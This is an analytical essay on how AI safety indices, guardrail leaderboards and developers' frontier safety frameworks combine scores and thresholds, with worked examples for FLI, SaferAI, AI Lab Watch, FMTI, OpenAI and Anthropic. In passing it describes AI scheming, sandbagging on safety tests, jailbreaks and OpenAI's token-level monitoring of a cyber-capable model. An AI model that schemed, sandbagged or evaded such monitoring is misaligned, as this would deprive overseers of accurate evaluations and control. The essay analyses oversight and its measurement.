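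Who does the scoring also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies evaluate reported jailbreaks using opaque internal procedures and have an incentive to downplay them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which does jailbreak testing. A published rule would let outsiders check the arithmetic, and Anthropic's ban on lowering the total would prevent one way of downplaying a finding. But a company could still choose low scores for the individual factors, particularly capability gain.

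### A guardrail leaderboard that penalizes weak spots

HiveTrace publishes a leaderboard for guardrails, the filters that check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. A guardrail can make two kinds of mistake, blocking harmless text or letting harmful text through. HiveTrace combines the results in three steps:

1. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmless text that the guardrail lets through and the share of harmful text that it catches.
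2. For each group of related datasets, such as those about jailbreaks, it takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores.
3. For the final score, it takes the geometric mean of the group scores.

Suppose there are three groups, each with four datasets, and a guardrail correctly classifies 95% of the harmless text and 95% of the harmful text in every dataset. Its final score is 0.95. The table shows the effect of it catching only 20% of the harmful text in one jailbreak dataset, under HiveTrace's rule and under plain averages at every step.

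| | HiveTrace's rule | Plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the weak dataset | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Score for its group | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Final score | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Final score if all the other datasets were perfect | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The weak dataset lowers the guardrail's score by 0.11 points under HiveTrace's rule, nearly four times as much as under plain averages. Perfect results on the other 11 datasets would lift the score above the original 0.95 under plain averages, but only to 0.87 under HiveTrace's rule, which is therefore partly compensatory.

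In HiveTrace's example, the group scores 0.65 although its weakest dataset scores 0.33, so HiveTrace overstates the effect when it says that the weakest dataset defines the group score. The penalty also shrinks at each step, so a buyer who saw only the final 0.84 would have no reason to suspect that the guardrail misses four fifths of the harmful text in one dataset.

The formula for the final score covers only groups with scores above zero, but a guardrail that catches nothing in one dataset gets a zero for the whole group. If the publisher counts the zero, the final score is also zero. If it leaves the group out, the guardrail in the example returns to 0.95, so it scores higher by catching nothing than by catching 20%. A publisher that uses harmonic or geometric means should say how it treats zeros.

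## How do company safety indices reach an overall grade?

Company safety indices grade AI developers on what they do and disclose, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers or explain where their training data came from. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

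The best-known index comes from the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index also publish overall scores. All four let a strong result in one area offset a weak result in another, and none requires a minimum result in any area.

### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

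| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results and past incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies and treats risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
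| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions |

The overall grade takes four steps:

1. The institute collects evidence on each indicator from public documents and a survey of the companies.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade per domain. Not every expert grades every domain.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain.
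4. It averages the six domain scores, each counting equally.

Each expert decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. One expert might average the four existential safety indicators, while another might apply a gated rule and give an F to any company without a credible plan for controlling advanced AI, however much safety research it publishes.

But the last two steps reduce the effect of that expert's grade. Suppose six experts give a company a B in one domain and the seventh gives it an F for what they consider a disqualifying failing. The domain score is 2.57, a C+, and the F lowers the company's overall score by only 0.07. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts behind a C+ agreed.

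The experts sometimes disagree about what missing evidence means. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Averaging combines scores based on these different interpretations into one number.

Converting letters to numbers also affects the result. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 points more than an F. An expert who raises a company from F to D- therefore adds about twice as much to its score as one who raises it from C to C+.

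Weighting the domains equally gives their indicators unequal weights. If an expert counted every indicator in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the expert's overall grade for a company, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1.7%. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

### Overall grades and worst domains

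The table compares the published results with two recalculations. The third column averages each company's published letter grades in the six domains, using the institute's own conversion to numbers. The fourth shows what each company's overall grade would be if it equaled the company's lowest domain grade.

| Company | Published score and grade | Average of the six letters | Worst domain grade | Domains with an F |
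|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 | D+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 | D+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 | D | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 | F | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.57 | F | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.68 | F | 2 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.45 | F | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.23 | F | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.12 | F | 5 |

Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, but its B+ for information sharing and B for governance helped raise its overall grade to a C+. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety. One of them, Meta, still got a D+ overall.

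Existential safety is the worst domain, or tied for worst, at every company, so grading each company by its worst domain would give the same grades as ignoring the other five domains. Meta, with one F, would get the same grade as Mistral, with five. This is a drawback for an index meant to reward progress, because a company with an F for existential safety could improve in every other domain without changing its overall grade.

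An average lets high grades in some domains offset a very low grade in another. A company with an A in five domains and a zero in existential safety would score 3.33, a B+. Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B-, and it could get there by raising its information sharing grade from B+ to A, without improving its plans for controlling advanced AI.

### Why the letters and the scores don't match

The Future of Life Institute seems to round scores down, giving a letter only to companies that reach its full value. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the published letters, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. If the institute rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, some would probably be lower. The institute lists Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). In the previous edition, from December 2025, Alibaba Cloud likewise received a D- for a score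 of 0.98.

Rounding down loses the most information at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's five Fs can't all be zeros, because its overall score would then be below 0.2. A reader who recalculated the overall grades from the letters would grade Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lower than the institute does, and would rank Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

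The report's grade tables list OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but the text introducing the results lists it as a C+. The C fits the way the institute grades the other companies. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, just above the boundary for a C+, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

That drop is too small to mean much. One expert lowering OpenAI's grade in one domain from B to C- would be enough to cause it, if all seven experts graded that domain. Between the editions, the institute also added an expert to the panel and two indicators to the current harms domain.

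The report is also inconsistent about existential safety. Its summary and the Future of Life Institute's web page both say that no company scored above a C- there. That is true, but it implies that at least one company got a C-, and the best grade in the tables is a D+.

### An average inside an average

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results, and each benchmark has its own average. A model's answers to HarmBench, one of HELM Safety's five datasets, pass through five rounds of combining before they reach the company's grade:

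1. HELM averages the ratings of individual answers into a HarmBench score.
2. It averages that score with four others.
3. An expert weighs the HELM average against eight other indicators.
4. The institute averages the experts' grades for the domain.
5. It averages the domain with five others.

If an expert counted the nine indicators equally, the HELM average would make up 1/54 of the company's overall score, and HarmBench 1/270. A complete failure on HarmBench would then barely affect the final grade. The experts don't have to rely on the HELM average, though, because the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets also list the five dataset scores.

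The sheets do the same for a set of six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. These measure, among other things, how often attackers can manipulate an AI agent, how often a model lies under pressure and how well its confidence matches its accuracy on exam questions. Another test uses hazardous virology questions that models should refuse. The sheets describe this result as a refusal rate but count lower numbers as better, so it is presumably the percentage of questions a model did not refuse.

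On that reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to refuse 84.0% of the virology questions, compared with 43.9% for xAI's Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 still has the better (lower) average over the six tests, 42.3 to Grok's 47.1, largely because it lied far less often and was harder to manipulate. A company choosing a model for a biology platform would learn more from the virology result alone than from the average.

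Some models are also missing results. Alibaba's Qwen has no score for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests. The other seven models scored between 41.5 and 90.9 on the missing test. A score in that range would give Qwen an average between 53.9 and 62.1 and a rank anywhere from fourth to seventh of eight. The sheets have no results for Meta's Muse Spark from any of the four benchmarks, so Meta's D- for current harms must come from the other five indicators.

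The sheets include a total for TrustLLM, although its developers did not calculate one. This total matches the simple average of the six TrustLLM dimensions, apart from rounding. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest total, 0.62, in which its 0.89 for machine ethics offsets its 0.40 for fairness.

### When one failing seems to have decided a domain

The experts' freedom to set their own weights appears to have mattered for xAI. Its Grok 4.3 did as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four benchmark averages and better on the other, but xAI's grade for current harms was far worse:

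| | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Grade for current harms | C | F |

Reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual abuse images of children on a large scale. Google DeepMind also did better than xAI on at least one other indicator, because it marks AI-generated text and images so that people can identify them. xAI's failing grade is still roughly what one would expect if experts thought good benchmark scores couldn't make up for such a serious incident.

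At the next step, good grades in other domains could have made up for xAI's grade for current harms, which was the lowest the experts could give. A C would have raised xAI's overall score by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, enough for a D- or at most a low D, so the low grade changed the overall result by one or two grades.

The current harms domain also includes military use. Anthropic has the domain's highest grade, a B-, although reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls this the index's central contradiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but said that even a use like the reported one would not cross the company's red lines,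 because a human made the final decision.

The ranking and the criticism are compatible, since first place means only that Anthropic had the highest average of the nine companies. A reader who considers military use decisive would need a separate grade for that indicator, but the experts grade only whole domains.

The institute acknowledges that letting experts choose weights can make their grades less consistent. It also warns that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. For current harms, it treats benchmark results as a floor because they miss effects such as users' self-harm and growing dependence on AI.

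### SaferAI averages 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) score 12 companies on 65 criteria. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the company's framework addresses it. The researchers then calculate weighted averages within four dimensions, which count equally towards the total.

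| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

Anthropic comes first because of its high score for governance. OpenAI's results are more even, so it would overtake Anthropic under a harmonic mean (33% to 31%) or a worst-category rule (28% to 21%). The worst-category rule would also move xAI from joint eighth place to joint last with Cohere, a Canadian developer, because both score 5% in their worst category.

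The weights can change the order of companies with similar totals. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, which does better on risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for a little over a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead.

High scores can also offset low ones within each dimension. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives the weights and scores from an earlier version of SaferAI's ratings. Risk governance made up a quarter of the overall rating, and decision-making made up a quarter of risk governance. Decision-making had four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic scored 0% on having a risk committee of managers, 25% on naming who is responsible for each risk, and 75% each on its release decisions and its procedure for escalating incidents, for an average of 44%. Each criterion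 was 1/64 of the total, so setting up a committee that earned full marks would have raised Anthropic's overall rating by only 1.6 percentage points.

For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues count only the better of two approaches. A company that doesn't evaluate its own models thoroughly can still get full marks by commissioning thorough evaluations from outsiders. This makes sense because both approaches serve the same purpose. A weighted average, however, lets a higher score on any criterion offset a lower score on any other, at a rate set by the weights, and it is harder to argue that a good whistleblowing policy serves the same purpose as a limit on dangerous capabilities.

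The researchers want companies to use a gated rule. Under their model framework, a company that reaches a set level of risk must pause development or deployment unless it has safeguards of a set strength. But they rate companies' frameworks by averaging scores, so a company can make up for a weak commitment to pause with detailed provisions on other subjects.

A company that matched the best result any of the 12 achieved on each criterion would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but this hypothetical company would still score only 28% on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

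A high score doesn't guarantee good safeguards, because the criteria measure whether a company's framework describes a process, not whether the process works. Nor does it guarantee that the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that ranks third.

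The scores in the table cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the current scores may differ.

The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its experts. They graded Google DeepMind (C) slightly above Meta (C-), the reverse of SaferAI's order. Companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so the weights may not be the only reason the order differs. The experts also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, although neither has published a framework. Both would have received an F under a rule that required a published framework to pass.

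### AI Lab Watch publishes its weights as judgment calls

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do to avert extreme risks. It calculates a weighted mean of seven category scores. These are the results from July 2025 for the three leading companies, as listed by AI Lab Watch (2025):

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
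| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing risks from scheming AI | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

"Scheming" means that an AI pretends to share its developer's goals while working against the developer's safety measures. Scheming and security preparations together make up a third of the weight but contribute only about one of Anthropic's 27 points. Risk assessment and safety research together contribute 21.

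The exact weights matter little here. With equal weights, the three companies would score 26%, 20% and 15%, which leaves their order unchanged. A worst-category rule would put Google DeepMind (4%) just ahead of Anthropic (3%), but a one-point difference between estimates this low doesn't justify ranking one above the other.

Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls and endorses the written assessments more than the numbers. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and admitted to not feeling great about the numbers. When one reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then displayed so many of them, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, added that the numbers help readers find the parts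 worth reading, usually where companies differ most or score unusually high or low.

That is a good argument for the category scores but a weaker one for the total, which hides those differences. Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or 50% meant. SaferAI defines 50% on a single criterion as a structured approach with important gaps, which partly answers the question. That definition doesn't carry over to an average, because a company can reach 50% by doing everything moderately well or half of it perfectly.

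### One point for each disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each of 100 indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

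Under this rule, a topic's weight is the number of indicators about it. Acquiring training data has 12 indicators, the model's risks have five, and measures to reduce those risks have five. A company that disclosed nothing about risks or these measures could still score 90, behind only IBM's 95.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced the old indicators and made several of them stricter. The average score fell 17 points from the year before, to 41. Some of that fall may come from the changed indicators, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had previously disclosed.

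Participation affects the scores too. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, but the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13.

The aggregation rule sometimes makes almost no difference to which company ranks higher. Anthropic disclosed sufficient information on all but two of the indicators on which OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were rewards for people who report flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Without those exceptions, no set of positive weights could put OpenAI ahead.

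The index gives points for disclosure, not safety, so a developer that published alarming results from its risk tests would get credit for publishing them. xAI and Midjourney share the lowest score, 14, but their practices may be better or worse than that score suggests.

### What a minimum requirement would change

| Index | Areas and weights | Overall result | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
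| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Six domains, equal weights | Mean of the domain scores, as a letter | Anthropic 2.66, Mistral 0.33 |
| SaferAI | Four dimensions, equal weights | Mean of the dimension scores | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Seven categories, weights from 6% to 27% | Weighted mean | Anthropic 27%, DeepSeek 1% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Three domains with 34, 30 and 36 indicators | Total out of 100 | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |

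Any of these publishers could keep its average and add a minimum for each area. If the AI Safety Index required at least a D in every domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and the other six companies would fail. Only Anthropic and OpenAI would meet a minimum of 20% in each of SaferAI's dimensions. No company would meet a minimum of 5% in every AI Lab Watch category.

Requiring even one point on every topic in the transparency index would exclude at least six of the 13 companies. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

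These limits are arbitrary, and publishers would have to justify the ones they chose. They would also have to decide which areas deserve a minimum, since few people would fail a company for not disclosing how much water it used to train a model. But a minimum does draw attention to specific weaknesses. Google DeepMind would miss the 20% limit in only one of SaferAI's dimensions, risk governance, where it scored 11%. The Future of Life Institute identifies the same problem, noting that it remains unclear who inside the company could stop a release without its executives' approval.

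## When do frontier safety frameworks require safeguards?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. It requires safeguards once a model crosses any one capability threshold, and it does not give the model a grade.

The frameworks therefore use a gated rule across domains. But developers also use judgment to decide, from many tests, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and later whether its safeguards are good enough for release. This leaves some room in both decisions for good results to offset bad ones.

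### OpenAI: three categories with two thresholds each

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold.

| Category | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
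| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
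| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Critical safeguards apply during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, whereas High safeguards against misuse only have to be in place by release.

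The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

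### Anthropic: four thresholds and two sets of measures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | The AI system can... | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve its current protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and security controls |
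| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses; identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk |
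| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attack testing and external review |

The industry recommendations are stricter. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with novel weapons. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

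The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and release if two conditions are met. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and there must be clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A similar commitment applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Crossing only a weapons threshold triggers neither commitment, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

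Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it affects development and release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

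The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and an exploratory part deals with models that might undermine human control. The framework recommends stronger security for greater dangers, with level 2 on RAND's five-level scale for weapons and cyberattacks and level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

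Before Google DeepMind makes a model generally available, a corporate governance body must approve the model's safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case must be adequate for each critical capability level the model has reached.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta identifies specific catastrophes in these areas and assesses how much a model would contribute to them. If the model would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta rates the risk critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly without fully enabling the catastrophe, Meta rates the risk high and doesn't release the model until safeguards have lowered the risk to moderate.

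xAI's *Risk Management Framework* from August 2025 sets numerical limits on how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. On MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie under pressure, it should lie less than half the time.

Numerical limits are easy to check, but a limit on a pooled rate lets good results on some questions offset bad results on others in the same domain. For example, if 4% of the restricted questions were about one toxin, a model that answered all of those and refused the rest would stay below the 5% limit.

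### One crossing is enough, but only in a listed domain

Under all of these frameworks, a model that crosses a threshold in one domain needs safeguards, however weak it is in the others. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would need OpenAI's High safeguards even if it were useless for cyberattacks and AI research. However, a gated rule covers only the domains the developer lists.

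| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | No | Exploratory | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |

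Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it doesn't require safeguards for a model just because OpenAI would rate that model High or even Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic may still add them, since the policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritizes most and other policies deal with further harms.

OpenAI's method for choosing its list is itself a strict rule. A category qualifies only if the risk meets all five criteria:

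- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A danger must meet all five criteria to get a threshold, however well it meets the other four. Psychologists described this conjunctive model in the 1970s, but here failing one criterion removes a danger from the list instead of blocking an AI model. The measurability criterion is the most questionable of the five, because not knowing how to test for a danger doesn't make it smaller.

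OpenAI places some dangers that don't meet its criteria for tracked categories in "research categories", which it continues to study. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy (acting for a long time without human direction) and sandbagging (doing worse on a safety test than in real use). Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can affect the safeguards for a tracked category. For example, if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI could respond to growing autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment.

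Whether a threshold joins its conditions with "or" or "and" also affects when a model crosses it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes two abilities joined by "or", so either is enough. Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies only when people rely heavily on the AI system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of pursuing goals on its own and hiding what it does. A highly deceptive model with little access wouldn't cross that threshold. This may be reasonable, since a model with less access can do less damage, but the same model could cross the threshold when a customer or the developer gives it more access.

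### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A low score on a test of dangerous capability is reassuring, unlike on benchmarks of harmful behaviour, where safer models score higher. Offsetting here means that a developer discounts an alarming result on one test because the model did poorly on others.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. If a model stays below these, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the High capability threshold and take no further action. If the model exceeds them, the group can decide that it has crossed the High threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The final judgment depends on all the evidence, including how reliable each test is.

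OpenAI's framework doesn't give a formula for this judgment, and a simple one would probably work badly. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests five stages of the process: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that reaches 90% of an expert's performance on four stages and 10% on the fifth averages 74%. That average overstates the danger if an attacker needs help with every stage, because the attacker would get stuck on the fifth. It understates the danger if the attacker already knows how to do the fifth stage. A worst-case rule that counted only the highest score would flag nearly every model that is good at ideation.

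OpenAI's testing for chemical weapons has a clearer gap. The company groups them with biological weapons in one category, but it prioritizes the biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was weak in biology but dangerously good at chemistry might therefore look safe. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe. That is a good reason to spend more effort on them, but it doesn't make biology tests a good measure of a model's ability in chemistry.

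Safeguard decisions also depend on how a developer handles doubt, since it can't be sure it has found a model's full ability. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document describes test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. It also reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. Under this approach, one unresolved alarming result can be enough to treat a model as past the threshold. This brings the judgment closer to a gated rule, although the company still decides whether doubt remains.

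Anthropic has moved away from tests with fixed pass marks. Its original policy specified evaluations in advance, but since October 2024 the policy has required an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic feared that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off the trigger too early. The current policy states that Anthropic can't yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will settle the question. In a February 2026 update on its automated research threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

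The current definition of that threshold allows a form of offsetting. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress could accelerate dramatically because of automated research. For the second route, Anthropic has to see or expect twice the normal rate of progress, and automation has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

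Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. If more compute and better algorithms together normally multiply effective computing power by nine each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in a year.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a constant or falling overall rate of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Suppose AI tools contribute 1.2 years' worth of normal progress in a year, but a computer chip shortage cuts progress from all other sources from 1 to 0.5. The total of 1.7 is below the threshold, although AI contributes about 70% of it. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a slowdown elsewhere might continue to hold back. But if the chip shortage ended, the rate would jump to 2.2 without any improvement in the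 AI tools.

### Can strong safeguards in one domain make up for weak ones in another?

Under OpenAI's framework, strong safeguards in one area can't make up for weak safeguards in another. Each threshold has its own safeguard guidelines, and OpenAI has to show that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk associated with each threshold a model crosses. A model that is High in both biology and cybersecurity can't be released with poor protection against cyberattacks, even if its protection against biological misuse is excellent. Google DeepMind's framework has the same effect because it requires an adequate safety case for every level a model reaches.

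Safeguards can stand in for one another within a domain. OpenAI lists three claims it can use to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm:

- The model refuses to help, and jailbreaks don't change this.
- Monitoring catches misuse before it does too much damage.
- Only trustworthy people have access.

OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm, but one of these claims may be enough for each route. A model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore pass if OpenAI offered it only to carefully vetted laboratories. Jailbreak resistance and restricted access serve the same purpose, as do the alternative criteria in SaferAI's ratings.

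OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in a risk category if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause applies only to the affected category, so a competitor's release of a cyber model without comparable safeguards wouldn't justify weaker biological safeguards.

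Some safeguards cover one domain, while others cover the whole model. A filter for questions about pathogens affects only biology. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a thief who copied them would get all the model's abilities. So a model rated High only in self-improvement gets stronger security for everything it can do, but it doesn't automatically get new filters against biological misuse.

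One recent OpenAI rule extends even further beyond the domain that triggered it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring every token (a short piece of text) that a model generates. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for evaluations, when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, the company extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses unrelated to hacking. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covers.

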